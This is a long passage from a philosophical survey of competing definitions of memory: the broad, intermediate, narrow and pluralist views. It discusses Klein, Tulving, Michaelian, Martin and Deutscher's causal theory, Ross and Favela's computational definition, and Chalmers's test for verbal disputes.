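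K.C. could not remember anything that had happened to him, but he knew many facts about what, where and when in his own life, so knowing such facts is a poor test of episodic memory. Tulving nevertheless writes that it would be inaccurate to call K.C.'s memory impaired, because the damage had spared most known forms of it, including skills, priming and factual knowledge. Tulving therefore supports a narrow view of *remembering* but uses "memory" widely, so Klein cannot cite him in support of restricting both words.

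Andonovski argues in *Autonoesis and the Galilean science of memory* that Tulving was proposing an empirical hypothesis, although the 1999 wording looks like a decision about how to use a term. Tulving believed that people have an episodic system distinct from the semantic one, but he needed evidence. Memory tests did not isolate the episodic system, because several systems normally contribute to any task. Even patients with dense amnesia could recall words from a studied list when given suitable cues, so a correct answer did not prove that episodic memory had produced it.

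Tulving supposed that autonoetic awareness accompanies episodic retrieval and no other kind. If so, reports of this awareness would be a more direct sign of the episodic system than correct answers. One way to collect these reports is the remember/know procedure, in which people recognise an item and then say whether they remember encountering it or merely know that they did. Andonovski calls the results "crucial data", meaning data that a theory with a separate episodic system predicts and its rivals do not. On Andonovski's account, Tulving emphasised awareness because it was good evidence, not because he thought it was the whole essence of episodic memory.

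Andonovski adds that Tulving's idea of episodic memory changed less between 1983 and 1997 than people suppose. Tulving did change his idea of semantic memory, which he came to think could also hold information about what, where and when. This explains why he kept calling the link between episodic memory and awareness a working hypothesis. This account fits less well with the 1997 paper by Wheeler, Stuss and Tulving, which called the link as much a matter of definition as of fact. Andonovski answers that scientists often use definitions as provisional hypotheses, to pick out something whose properties they then investigate.

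If he is right, Tulving's criterion is a hypothesis that may be false, and the narrow view cannot treat it as settled. Newer theories that group remembering with imagination have reopened the question of how episodic memory and autonoetic awareness are related. De Brigard doubts that autonoetic awareness is necessary for episodic memory. If it is not, Klein's criterion excludes some episodic memories as well as facts and skills.

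### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Klein also accuses his opponents of a part/whole error. He thinks memory consists of encoding, storage and retrieval together with the feeling of pastness, so calling a process memory because it has the first three is like calling concrete blocks and a set of blueprints a house. Michaelian replies that this assumes the feeling is a necessary part, which is the point in dispute. He is right, because people who think memory consists only of encoding, storage and retrieval disagree with Klein about what the whole is, and have not mistaken a part for it.

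Klein also argues that knowledge and skills are directed at the present and future, whereas memory is directed at the past. Michaelian thinks this confuses what a capacity is for with how it feels. Knowledge and skills presumably evolved to help people deal with what comes next, but so did recollection, which lets someone remember that a path flooded last spring and take another. Recollection does feel directed at the past, but knowing that Sacramento is the capital of California does not feel directed at the future, and need not feel directed at any time.

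Klein's own usage shows how difficult the restriction is to maintain. Earlier in the same year, he wrote that all organisms capable of memory are "subjectively oriented toward the future", using "memory" in the wide sense he later rejected.

The complaint about breadth is stronger, and Michaelian accepts that requiring only a causal link with the past admits too much. But he denies that only a feeling can narrow the class. One can instead require that the process preserve something from the earlier experience. A man who imagines how last week's party might have gone if it had rained uses information from the party, but he is not trying to preserve what happened. Michaelian prefers to require that content be encoded, stored and retrieved. He also points out that a patient, R.B., could describe scenes from his life without feeling that they were his own, and still said he was remembering them.

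### Klein's later distinction between remembering and memory

In 2018 Klein restated his position with a more detailed list of conditions. The content must be causally connected to the past and become an object of consciousness. It must come with a direct feeling of pastness, and the person must feel that the past in question is their own. Klein lists these two feelings separately because he thinks either can occur without the other.

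Klein also separates "remembering" from "memory". To remember, in his later sense, is to make stored content available to consciousness in any form, including as a fact, belief or rule. Every memory requires remembering, but a person can remember that the bishop moves diagonally without having a memory. This is closer to ordinary speech, in which people say they remember the rules of chess. Tulving uses the words the other way round, saying that K.C. has memory but cannot remember his past. In Klein's later terms, K.C. remembers many facts but has no memories. The two could still agree about what K.C. can do. Even in Klein's wider sense, a system without consciousness would not remember, because remembering brings content to consciousness.

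Klein applies the distinction to H.M., who became profoundly amnesic after surgeons removed tissue from his medial temporal lobes, regions deep in the sides of the brain. H.M. said he had no memory of anything since the operation, but he could learn new things. Researchers inferred that he had kinds of memory that do not involve reliving, and that he used the word "memory" too narrowly. Klein thinks that H.M. was right and that the researchers should change their criteria, because H.M. experienced what he retrieved only as knowledge or skill.

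Tulving can also take the patient's report seriously. A patient asked whether he has any memory of yesterday will naturally take the question to be about recollecting events. If H.M. understood the question that way, his denial was accurate, whatever else scientists call memory.

In the 2018 paper, Klein also argues that memory in the narrow sense is a natural kind. He observes that descriptions of reliving the past have remained stable since the Greeks, while ideas about personality, motivation and the self have changed a great deal. He admits that stability guarantees nothing, but thinks it is good evidence when the subject is experience itself. Even if he is right, reliving may be one natural kind within a larger one, just as gold is a kind of metal, so factual memory and recollection could still have something further in common.

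### What a researcher would gain

Klein accepts that his proposal would be little more than a dispute over words if it had no consequences for research. His clearest example is recognition tests. Suppose, using invented figures, that two people each correctly recognise 70 words from a list. One says she remembers seeing 50 and merely knows the other 20 were there. The other says he remembers seeing 10 and merely knows the other 60 were there. The usual score is 70 for both, but on the narrow view the first person has 50 memories and the second has 10. A researcher who reports only the total has not measured memory in Klein's sense.

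Studies link the medial temporal lobes with the storage of both episodic and semantic content, and the frontal lobes with autonoetic awareness. Klein takes this as provisional support for the idea that the brain stores content in a neutral form and that the feeling that it belongs to the past arises at retrieval. If this is right, he thinks researchers would do better to investigate how that feeling arises than to search for a separate store of episodic memories. He also objects to judging from a transcript whether someone was recollecting, because a person can know an event in detail without reliving it, or relive something as simple as one word on a list.

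These suggestions are useful, but researchers can follow them without restricting the word "memory". Tulving used the remember/know procedure while still calling factual knowledge a kind of memory. The benefit comes from measuring the feeling separately, which supporters of the other views can also do.

A better reason for singling out recollection is that it may have its own function. Klein suggests that it gives people confidence that some of what comes to mind really happened and is not fantasy or guesswork. In remember/know experiments, people are considerably more confident about items they say they remember than about items they say they know. He acknowledges that people can be sure of false recollections. Still, the feeling of remembering would be worth studying if it affects which thoughts people trust, even if other things also count as memory.

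The narrow view limits research on subjects who cannot describe their experience. Klein holds that behaviour reveals experience only through introspective report. A psychologist who adopted his definition could establish what a newborn baby or a snail had learned, but not whether it had any memories. Klein accepts this consequence, writing "so much the worse for our techniques" if they cannot capture the experience of remembering.

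## The intermediate view: memory as stored and retrieved information

Michaelian prefers the intermediate view to Klein's. He points out that Klein's account of the standard view runs two conditions together. The first is that a past experience helped to cause the present state. The second is that the person encoded some content, stored it and has now retrieved it. The first can hold without the second. The broad view requires only the first condition, the intermediate view adds the second, and the narrow view also adds Klein's feeling of reliving the past.

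| | A past experience helped to cause it | It retrieves stored content | It feels like reliving the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic memory, such as recalling a visit to Budapest | yes | yes | usually |
| Semantic memory, such as knowing that Budapest is the capital of Hungary | yes | yes | no |
| Procedural memory, such as riding a bicycle | yes | no | no |

On the intermediate view, people remember events and facts, but skills are not memories. Michaelian leaves open whether episodic memory always comes with a feeling of reliving the event. Both the causal condition and the claim that skills store no content need further explanation.

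### Martin and Deutscher's causal theory

Philosophers take their account of the causal condition mainly from Martin and Deutscher's 1966 paper. According to Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, it began with three conditions. A person remembers something only if:

1. he now represents it, within certain limits of accuracy;
2. he observed it or, if it was something private such as an itch, it was his own;
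3. his experience of it was "operative" in producing a state in him, or a series of states, that was finally operative in producing his present representation.

"Representing" covers more than describing or picturing something. Martin and Deutscher thought a person could represent a past event by painting it, and that a swimmer might best remember an event by repeating the movements in the water.

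The third condition excludes accounts of the past that are accurate only by chance. Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, imagine a man called Roger who goes to a magic show, loses all his memories in an accident, and then begins making up stories about his past. One of these happens to match the show in every detail. Roger was there and his story is accurate, but he does not remember the show, because his experience of it played no part in producing the story.

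A past experience can be an operative cause of remembering without being a necessary one. Suppose a man recalls the name of his hotel just as his wife is about to tell him. He would have heard it from her anyway, but he still remembers it, because his own past experience brought it to mind.

Martin and Deutscher saw that these conditions still admitted some cases of relearning. In their example, Kent has an accident and tells his friend Gray about it. A second accident destroys Kent's memory of the first, and Gray then tells him what happened. When Kent later describes the first accident, his experience of it has helped cause the description, by way of Gray. But like the man who got lost in the shopping mall, Kent has only relearned the story. Martin and Deutscher therefore added that the state the experience produced in Kent must itself help produce his response to a prompt. This still allows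 for reminders. If Gray's story brings back details that Gray never mentioned, Kent is remembering.

Martin and Deutscher rejected the rule that the causal chain in remembering must stay inside the person's body. A student who cannot remember some chemical formulae might burn them into his palm with a hot needle and read them by touch in the examination. The chain never leaves his body, yet he does not remember what he read in the book. They also imagined creatures who receive a metal box at birth and remember as we do while connected to it, but remember nothing without it. So a trace may lie outside the body, provided that it plays the right part in remembering.

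Finally, the trace had to be a "structural analogue" of the thing remembered, with at least as many features as there are details the person can relate. This also excludes a case in which a hypnotist at the magic show leaves Roger highly suggestible, and Roger later accepts whatever his friend Lane tells him about the show. Roger's suggestibility is a lasting effect of the show and helps to produce his account, but it preserves nothing about the show. Later philosophers mostly dropped the demand for structural similarity, because it settles in advance how brains represent things. Many kept the weaker requirement that the trace represent the event, so theirs is an intermediate view of memory for events.

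### The painter who believes he is inventing

Martin and Deutscher also described a painter who paints a scene he believes he has made up, but which exactly matches one he saw as a child. They held that he was remembering the childhood scene if a trace of it guided his painting, because he would then meet all their conditions.

An observer could only infer that such a trace existed, but some matches are better evidence than others. A match on a red barn beside a pond would prove little, whereas a match on a red barn with a ladder missing its third rung would be hard to explain as coincidence.

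The philosopher Dorothea Debus would not count the painter as remembering. She argues that a person who remembers something must be disposed to take it into account when judging what happened, and the painter is not. Michaelian and Robins reply that such a requirement, like Klein's feeling of reliving, may explain what makes a memory episodic without being necessary for memory in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that psychologists study people who have the experience of remembering an event but do not believe it happened. If these people do remember, remembering an event does not require believing that it happened.

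The painter's case shows that someone could retrieve information from his own past without knowing he was doing so. But like Claparède's patient, he is conscious throughout, so his case does not show that anything could remember without any consciousness.

### Which event does a trace belong to?

The example also assumes that the painter's trace came from one scene. But as Langland-Hassan explains in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, many memory researchers now think that several experiences can shape the same trace, and that people reuse it in recalling different events. If the painter had seen a dozen farms as a child and all of them shaped the trace, its existence would not settle which farm he was remembering, or whether he was remembering any particular one. To solve this, Langland-Hassan treats remembering as a process that combines traces with other information and cues, so the trace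 alone does not have to identify the event.

Sutton and Windhorst raise a different problem. Suppose a witness sees a green car crash in poor light and remembers it as blue. A friend she trusts tells her it was green, and from then on she remembers it as green. Her memory of the colour is now accurate, but the accurate detail came from her friend, so on Martin and Deutscher's conditions she does not remember that the car was green.

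Simulation theories, which treat remembering as a form of imagining one's past, drop the causal condition. Michaelian, who has defended such a theory, notes that the intermediate view would then require only encoding, storage and retrieval, and that none of the retrieved content would have to come from the remembered event. A woman could remember a particular party using only what she had retained from other parties, so remembering it would not show that she had kept any information from it.

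### Do skills store content?

Michaelian argues that skills should be excluded because practice can change the pathways that produce an action without storing information about how to perform it. A ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl without containing a description of the bowl, and a cyclist's steering can similarly follow a rule that nothing in her nervous system represents. Tulving thought that applying the terms encoding, storage and retrieval to behavioural skills was "awkward at best and silly at worst". In *Is memory a natural kind?*, Michaelian adds that non-declarative memory generally consists of changes to neurons within the systems that perform the task.

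Calling a skill "only" a changed connection does not distinguish it from a memory of a fact, because memories of facts may also consist of changed connections. On the distributed account of traces, which many philosophers accept, the brain stores what a person knows about Budapest in connections among neurons that also help to store other things. The difference between a skill and a fact must lie in what the change represents or in how the person can use it.

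A change does not have content just because an observer can learn about the past from it. The biologist learned as much from a poisoned cell as from a trained one, and by that standard every lasting effect would have content.

Content might instead require the possibility of error. A man who believes that a shop closes at six is wrong if it closes at five. It is harder to say whether a habit can be wrong. Suppose he moves house and keeps reaching for the light switch where it was in his old home. His habit might misrepresent the position of the switch, or it might just no longer work, and his movements fit both descriptions.

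Another possibility is flexible use. Knowing when the shop closes helps the man plan his afternoon, advise a neighbour or guess when the street will be quiet, whereas the habit of reaching to the left of the door seems to help only with the light. But many skills are more flexible than that habit. A pianist can play a practised piece more slowly, or on an unfamiliar piano. In *Memory Systems and the Mnemic Character of Procedural Memory*, Najenson (2022) examines Michaelian's two criteria, stored content and flexible retrieval, and concludes from several empirical cases that procedural memory is "neither contentless nor inflexible". In *Different Memory Systems are Not Different Memory Kinds*, he also argues that having different memory systems does not rule out a general kind that includes them all.

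Flexible use is probably the most practical of these criteria, because an experimenter can change the task and see whether the earlier learning still helps. But flexibility comes in degrees, so it would not produce the sharp boundary between facts and skills that Michaelian wants, and some skills might count as memory on the intermediate view.

### The doubt that remembering needs stored content

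Some philosophers go further and argue that even remembering facts or events does not always depend on stored content. Wittgenstein suggested that remembering can sometimes consist simply in doing or saying something. A man asked where the spoons are may walk straight to the right drawer. He remembers where they are, but it does not follow that he consulted an inner record.

Radical enactivists reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They hold that cognition, at its most basic, consists in an organism's active dealings with its surroundings, which do not require inner states with content. Hutto and Peeters argue in *The Roots of Remembering* (2018) that nobody has a workable scientific account of what gives a physical state its content, or of how that content could affect anything. A pattern of connections influences other neurons through its physical properties. If these properties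 explain all its effects, it is unclear what we add by saying that the pattern is about last summer. On this view, experience still leaves traces that later events reactivate, but the traces have no content.

Neumann (2026), in *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it*, replies that without content we could not engage with the world in a sophisticated and continuous way. This is a reason to look for a theory of content, but it does not supply one. Enactivists must also explain how a person can correctly recall twenty details of a room, which requires some state that would have been different if the room had been different. They can accept that there is such a state and deny that this dependence gives it content, just as the number of rings in a tree depends on its age without being a statement about it. The remaining disagreement is about what content requires besides this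 dependence.

Some causal theorists now accept traces without content. In Denis Perrin's theory, perceiving a scene makes it easier to construct the same scene again later, although no content passes from the first occasion to the second. If that is right, recalling an event is rather like exercising a skill, and the table's distinction between episodic and procedural memory largely disappears. Hutto and Peeters believe that contentless traces are incompatible with the main causal and simulation theories. *Memory without content?*, by Michaelian and Sant'Anna, examines that claim.

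### Ross and Favela's definition for brains and computers

Ross and Favela (2019), in *A Definition of Memory for the Cognitive Sciences*, define memory as a process that carries information forward in time while keeping it useful for the system's own computations. They intend this definition to cover both brains and computers.

On this view, information is a reduction in uncertainty. Saying that a tossed coin landed on either heads or tails rules out only that it landed on its edge. If the chance of that was one in a thousand, the remark reduces the listener's uncertainty by about 0.01 bits. Computation is the processing of objects by rules that depend on only some of their properties. A calculator's output, for instance, depends on which digits the user enters and in what order, but not on how hard she presses the keys.

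On this view, a system must store information in a form that its own rules can read. Ross and Favela call the structure of this form a syntax. After a computer's processor edits a picture, it sends the result to a storage device and can load it later without repeating the editing, because it reads the stored pattern by the same conventions it used to write it. If the computer looks up an address outside its permitted range, it may find some physical state there, but it cannot interpret that state reliably, so the state is not part of its memory. By contrast, a USB stick is external memory for any computer that can read it, as is a shopping list for anyone who knows the language.

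Ross and Favela also argue that a system that has to represent many different things needs an efficient syntax. If a calculator used a separate character for every whole number below 10¹⁰⁰, it would need more characters than there are atoms in the known universe. With ten digits it needs at most 100 places per number, and with ones and zeros at most 333. They infer that brains must also build their representations from a small stock of elements.

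This definition gives a reason to exclude the shape-memory alloy, which keeps an effect of its mould but has no rules for reading that effect as information. The reason depends on what counts as computing, however, because some philosophers think almost any object, even a rock, can be described as carrying out some computation. Ross and Favela respond by limiting the term "computation" to cases where the processed properties carry information relevant to the system. It is still difficult to say what would be relevant to a piece of metal or a single cell.

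Critics of this description of brains say that the computer is only the latest fashionable metaphor for the mind, after the hydraulic pump and the steam engine. Ross and Favela reply that computation is a field of mathematics, so it will not become obsolete with a particular machine any more than calculus would. To the objection that brains do not seem to manipulate digits, they answer that the objects of a computation need not be digital or numerical. They also argue for assuming inner processes, because an engineer can, without touching a circuit, predict from its wiring diagram what will open a contact.

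A harder objection is that nobody has found the brain's syntax. Ross and Favela answer that efficient codes do not resemble the messages they carry, and that natural selection had no reason to make the brain's code readable to scientists. This may be true, but it makes their definition difficult to test on brains. They say that if the definition is wrong, researchers will find no evidence of the persistent information it describes. But if an unreadable code can always explain a failure to find the syntax, it is unclear what result would count against the definition.

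The definition also requires a consistent syntax, which is difficult to reconcile with Ross and Favela's account of human error. In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people watched a film of a car accident and then answered questions about it. Those asked about cars that "smashed" into each other were more likely to report broken glass, which the film had not shown, than those asked about cars that "hit" each other. Ross and Favela say the wording changed the syntax people used to interpret what they had stored, and that the brain's syntax changes constantly. They would need to say how much it can change before the stored state stops being the person's memory.

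Ross and Favela also try to accommodate researchers who reject inner representations. In experiments by Boschker, Bakker and Michaels, expert climbers recalled more about the holds on a climbing wall than novices did, and paid more attention to what the holds could be used for. Boschker and colleagues explained this without mentioning computation. Ross and Favela claim that their definition still applies, because the experts' experience preserves "information" that the experts can "compute", which Ross and Favela explain as "use". If computing means no more than using, any lasting change that helps a system to act will count as memory, and their definition becomes a version of the broad view.

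### Do facts, events and computer files form one kind?

Michaelian also draws the boundary where he does because memory for facts and memory for events appear to belong to one natural kind. Both depend on the medial temporal lobe, whereas skills depend on other parts of the brain and vary greatly in kind. Klein objects that semantic memory is too varied to be a natural kind, because it includes facts, rules, images and language. Michaelian replies that episodic memory is varied too, so the objection would also disqualify it. Knowledge of how a restaurant meal goes can be elaborate, while a recollected episode can be as simple as seeing one word on a list.

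*Is memory a natural kind?* sets out a stricter test, based on the levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr described cognitive systems. Two memory systems belong to the same kind only if they share a task, a procedure and a physical mechanism for carrying it out. The paper argues that episodic and semantic memory pass because both make manageable amounts of past information available again quickly enough, and because their procedures and brain mechanisms are very similar.

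Digital computers fail the test. Human memory has to solve the problem of what to forget, which Michaelian says computer memory is not designed to do, and the procedures and hardware are quite different. Predictions of the distortions in human memory based on a computer's errors would usually be wrong. The point about forgetting depends on the machine's design, since engineers can write a program that selects what to delete, but the other differences would remain.

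A computer can therefore meet the condition of encoding, storage and retrieval without having the same kind of memory as a person. Ross and Favela can accept this, because their definition deliberately leaves out the physical means. This is a bigger problem for Michaelian, who wants a definition that picks out a natural kind, because his condition by itself also covers the computer.

### Is the view neutral about consciousness?

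The requirement to encode, store and retrieve content does not include consciousness. But Michaelian also identifies memory with declarative memory, whose content must by definition be open to consciousness. A system could meet the requirement without having declarative memory if it stored the location of some food and used this information to plan several different routes, but could never become conscious of it.

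A supporter of the intermediate view has to decide whether to keep the reference to declarative memory. If she does, saying that a program remembers something implies that the program could become conscious of it. If she keeps only the condition about content, a program can remember whether or not it is conscious. The second choice fits Michaelian's statement of his three conditions better and makes the definition easier to apply to animals and machines.

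The intermediate view is harder to apply than the broad view. Comparing a trained snail with an untrained one is not enough, because an experimenter would also have to show that the change in the snail has content, and philosophers do not agree on how to show this. Her theory of content could also make the view depend on consciousness. If only conscious beings could have states that are about anything, then only conscious beings could store content. To keep the view neutral about consciousness, she would need an account of content, such as Ross and Favela's, that applies whether or not the system is conscious.

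## The pluralist view: different definitions for different purposes

Supporters of the broad, intermediate and narrow views mostly assume that only one of the three definitions can be right. Pluralists choose a definition to suit the purpose of an inquiry. A biologist who studies nerve cells may use the broad definition, while a court that wants to know whether a witness saw an accident needs something closer to the narrow one. Pluralism is easy to defend because many words have more than one useful sense, but it is harder to say what would make a definition of memory a bad one.

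In *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, Finley (2025) points out that there is often more than one defensible way to classify things, and he offers several classifications of human memory. They rest on his definition of memory as "the transmission of information across time", which covers the immune system, genes, traces of the past in skin, hair and bone, and information that people keep in computers or in one another. Schacter's broken arm, which supporters of the broad view try to exclude, would presumably count, because a healed fracture carries information about a fall.

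### Tulving's 256 kinds of memory

Psychologists have more names for kinds of memory than anyone could defend as separate kinds. In 2007 Tulving published a chapter called "Are There 256 Different Kinds of Memory?", after collecting 256 terms in which researchers had added a qualifying word to "memory". Renoult and Rugg, in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, quote his remark from that year that "memory" had become "just an umbrella term covering all the different kinds". He thought the old dream of a comprehensive theory of memory was now as irrelevant as psychological theories about umbrellas.

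The number is so high partly because researchers name memories by many criteria. *A typology of memory terms* (2007) includes contrasts between conscious and unconscious memory, between intentional and incidental learning, and between remembering the past and remembering to do something later. It also sorts memories by how long they last. One act can therefore have several names. For example, a woman who deliberately recalls the words on last week's shopping list shows explicit, verbal and long-term memory.

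Many names for kinds of memory come from tasks. Recognition memory, for example, is whatever enables people to pass a recognition test. Schacter and Tulving treated such categories as mere descriptions and distinguished them from memory systems, which are structures in the brain with their own ways of working. Andonovski, Sutton and McCarroll explain in *Eliminating Episodic Memory?* that a task usually draws on several systems and a system contributes to many tasks. If the people in one experiment recollect the words they recognise and those in another merely find them familiar, findings about "recognition memory" from the first may not hold in the second.

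Schacter and Tulving therefore set conditions for adding a system to the list. Researchers should not define its function too narrowly, and they should describe it at more than one level, such as what it does and which parts of the brain are involved. They should also find that it works differently from other systems on a wide range of tasks, because it is fairly easy to find a single task on which two things differ. Michaelian gives the example of a supposed kind devoted to "early morning episodic memories". A sleep researcher might have a good reason to use that label to identify the recollections she was studying, but it would give her no reason to expect them to have anything in common beyond the time of day.

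A pluralist can accept all 256 names as descriptions. The harder cases are definitions that people use to draw conclusions, for example when a neurobiologist expects research on snails to explain something about human memory.

### A definition as a hypothesis

In *What Counts as a Memory?*, Colaço (2022) proposes that researchers treat a broad definition of memory as a hypothesis. They provisionally group phenomena together, then test whether what they learn about one also holds for the others. He calls this stage "kinding in progress", because scientists are still working out which phenomena belong together. His examples include research on RNA transfer between snails and on trained flatworms that later regrow their heads. We usually expect a definition to state the properties that members of a category share. A broad definition of memory seems poor by that standard, since it covers both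 a woman's recollection of her wedding and a snail's stronger reflex.

People retain more when they spread their study over several days than when they cram. A biologist who groups the snail's sensitization with human memory has a reason to predict something similar in the snail. To test this, she could give two groups the same number of shocks, one group in a single session and the other over four days, and touch their siphons a week later. If the spread-out shocks have the longer-lasting effect, as experimenters have found in *Aplysia*, she has learned something her definition did not guarantee, because it required only that some change last. She can then ask whether the same chemical steps explain the advantage in both species.

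Such a definition fails if the tests reveal no new similarities, or only superficial ones. Colaço's condition is easier to apply if we ignore similarities that follow from the definition itself. The biologist grouped snails and people together because both respond differently after an experience, so that similarity is not a discovery. Other similarities are superficial because nothing further follows from them. Finley counts body modification as a form of memory. A tattoo fades over the years, much as a person's French vocabulary does, and re-inking it resembles revising vocabulary. But learning Spanish words can interfere with a person's French, while we don't expect a new tattoo on one arm to blur a tattoo on the other.

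Colaço considers three objections, one of which is that the phenomena are too dissimilar, since a snail's reflex is nothing like the recollection of a wedding. Known differences, however, do not rule out undiscovered similarities. A bat's wing and a whale's flipper look and work quite differently, yet anatomists found corresponding bones in them. This reply is good while few tests have been done, but it gets weaker with each test that finds no similarity.

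One objection is that memory as a whole is not a natural kind, so a definition that covers all of it groups things that do not belong together. Michaelian concludes that psychologists should not aim for a general theory of memory. For example, he says that John Anderson's theory, which describes memory as the management of a huge database of facts and experiences, could apply at most to declarative memory. Colaço replies that people can use a definition to find out whether some phenomena form a kind, so they need not know this beforehand. Michaelian allows that kinds differ in how much one can infer from them, since findings about episodic memory carry over to other episodic memories more widely than to declarative memory in general. Findings might carry over from snails to people in a few respects and fail to in most others. Whether those few would be enough to call memory a natural kind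 depends partly on where one sets the standard.

The remaining objection is that scientists already know a great deal about memory, and a definition should reflect that knowledge. This would be a fair criticism of a definition meant to summarise what they know, but not of one used as a hypothesis, because researchers who adopt it still base their predictions on what they already know. The biologist could not have predicted the effect of spreading out the shocks without knowing how people learn.

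The replies do not remove one weakness in Colaço's proposal. The biologist could have made the same prediction without defining memory, by noticing that snails and people both learn. The broad definition gave her a reason to look, but her result supports a claim about spacing, and would support it equally well if she had called the snail's change "plasticity". Because she can always try one more comparison, it is also hard to say when she should give up the definition.

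### Do snails literally remember?

The philosopher Carrie Figdor argues in *Pieces of Mind* (2018) that psychological verbs apply literally to much simpler organisms than us. Opponents of the broad view sometimes say instead that a snail remembers only in a figurative sense, as a dry garden "wants" rain. Part of Figdor's evidence is that scientists use the same mathematical models for people and for other species. In one widely used model, a person gradually accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold and then chooses, so choices between similar options take longer. Fruit flies also take longer to choose between similar strengths of a smell, and a model of this type fits their choices. Figdor concludes that flies decide in the same sense as people do. She rejects the assumption that the human case sets the standard and that other species can only approximate it.

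The argument would be weaker for memory if it rested on the shape of a curve. People tend to forget quickly at first and then more slowly, but a cup of coffee cools in the same way and has no memory. The fly model is more persuasive because its parts, the evidence and the threshold, plausibly correspond to something in the fly. A model of memory would also need parts that correspond to something in the snail, such as a quantity for how well it has learned.

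Michaelian's argument about skills supports the opposite conclusion. We can describe a thermometer as processing information, but he thinks we should drop that description because physics explains everything the thermometer does. He says the same of a reflex pathway that experience has altered. If he is right, a psychological model might fit a snail perfectly and still give us no reason to use psychological words literally. Figdor could reply that changes in nerve cells presumably explain human choices as well, so the same principle might stop us from using those words literally for people. Michaelian's answer depends on his view that stored facts enter into reasoning, which we never have to mention when describing the reflex.

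The philosopher Robert Rupert doubts that there is a generic kind "memory". In papers published in 2004 and 2013, he argued against the idea that a person's notebook can be part of her memory. Human memory shows effects that a notebook doesn't. For example, people who have learned one set of word pairs have trouble learning new partners for the same words, whereas crossing out an old telephone number in a notebook doesn't make the new one harder to read. People also remember a pair better if they make up their own phrase to link the words than if someone supplies it. A kind broad enough to include both human memory and notebooks would leave out the properties that psychologists study, so it would explain very little. Rupert concluded in 2013 that cognitive science, as it stood, gave no reason to believe in such a kind.

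His two effects are useful to Colaço's biologist because she could look for them in another species. Colaço also holds that a broad definition does not commit anyone to Figdor's literalism. A researcher can group a snail's reflex with human recollection to compare them, and leave open whether "remember" means the same in both cases. If the comparison fails, she can drop the grouping. A literalist has more to defend, because she has claimed that the snail remembers.

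### What survives a ban on the word

Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* offers a method for finding out how much of this dispute concerns words. It begins with a story told by William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the trunk between them, and people argue about whether he has gone round the squirrel. He has if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved, so separating the two meanings settles the argument.

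In less obvious cases, Chalmers recommends banning the disputed word and its synonyms. The two sides then look for a sentence without those words that they still disagree about, and whose truth or falsity would help settle the original dispute. If they find one, they should argue about that sentence instead; otherwise, their dispute was probably verbal.

By this test, Klein and Hering's disagreement about the sleeping woman who will recall a face in the morning is verbal, since they differ only over whether to call what lasts through the night a memory. This applies only to the two of them because, as Chalmers stresses, two people's dispute over a sentence can be verbal while two other people's dispute over it is factual. Someone who believed that the woman was reliving the meeting all night would disagree with both Klein and Hering about the facts.

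When one bans "remember" and "memory" from the whole debate, at least four questions survive:

1. Did the experience leave a trace that can still affect what the system does?
2. Does the trace carry content about the experience?
3. When the system uses the trace, does it feel like returning to the past?
4. Are the mechanisms similar enough for findings about one system to hold for another?

Causal and simulation theorists still disagree about whether remembering a particular event requires a trace of that event, though hardly anyone thinks that the past affects us with nothing in between. Their disagreement is partly about how much of what people recall comes from the event itself, which experiments can investigate.

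The question about content is harder, because the word "content" may also be causing a verbal dispute. Chalmers advises repeating the procedure in such cases. With "content" banned too, one can still ask whether the trace would have been different if the experience had been different, whether the trace could be mistaken, and whether the system can use it for a new task. Michaelian and Najenson disagree about this last question for skills, and experiments can help to settle it. Radical enactivists and their opponents may agree on all such results and still differ over whether a trace is about anything. In that case, either their dispute is verbal, or "about" expresses something so basic that no other words can replace it.

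Chalmers allows that a disagreement can be real even if people can't state it without the disputed word. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning that word would leave people unable to state their moral disagreements, but the disagreements would still be real. The question about feeling may be similar. Without the words "feel", "conscious" and "experience", it is very difficult to say what separates the view that a scrub jay relives hiding its food from the view that it only uses stored information, but that doesn't show that people who disagree about this are arguing only about words.

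The question about mechanisms is the one Colaço, Michaelian and Rupert disagree about. Part of it is factual, namely which findings carry over. The other part is how many findings must carry over before one speaks of a single kind, and two researchers who agree on every experiment could answer that differently.

Chalmers's subscripts make it harder to confuse one question with another. Let remember₁ stand for the broad sense, remember₂ for the intermediate and remember₃ for the narrow. The snail with the longer reflex remembers₁ the shocks, but the claim that it remembers₃ them needs separate evidence.

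People can also agree in words while disagreeing about the facts. Andonovski and colleagues describe how the meaning of "episodic memory" has changed. In Tulving's 1983 book, the term named a specialised brain system that was supposed to explain why people can relive their past. Many researchers now think one system produces both memories and imagined events, and they use the term for one of its products. A follower of Tulving and a supporter of the newer theory can both say that people have episodic memory, although only the first believes in the system Tulving meant.

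### Does pluralism settle anything?

Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over. But the choice of word can matter even when everyone agrees on the facts. Chalmers gives the examples of contracts and laws, and of words like "torture" that carry a moral judgement. "I remember" is another such expression, because a witness who says it claims the authority of someone who was there. The philosopher Carl Craver separates an empirical sense of "memory" from an epistemic one, which concerns knowing what happened. A psychologist can call a vivid but false recollection a memory when she studies how it arose. If she calls it a memory in court without explaining what she means, the jury may take the recollection to be true.

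The jury cannot yet rely on ordinary usage to decide which sense is correct. *Experimental philosophy of memory* (2021) reviews studies that asked people without training in philosophy about imagined cases, and concludes that there are still too few such studies to show that laypeople and experts share a concept. The early results do not favour any one definition. People sometimes say that someone remembers an event that never took place. They are also more likely to accept a false image as a memory when it matches what the person experienced than a true image that does not. They do not treat relearning cases like Kent's as clear examples of either memory or something else.

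Klein would object to letting each field keep its own definition. He insists that his proposal is more than "semantic hair-splitting", because the words researchers use affect the questions they ask. He is right about that effect, but it is also a reason to have more than one definition, because the wide use of "memory" led biologists to investigate snails, while the narrow use leads psychologists to ask how the feeling of pastness arises.

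His point does count against a pluralism that requires nothing of researchers. Neurobiologists can already call a longer reflex "long-term memory" without argument, and psychologists can report recognition scores as memory without asking what people felt. If a pluralist merely tells both groups that their usage is legitimate, neither has any reason to change it or to find out whether their results bear on each other, and all four questions remain unanswered.

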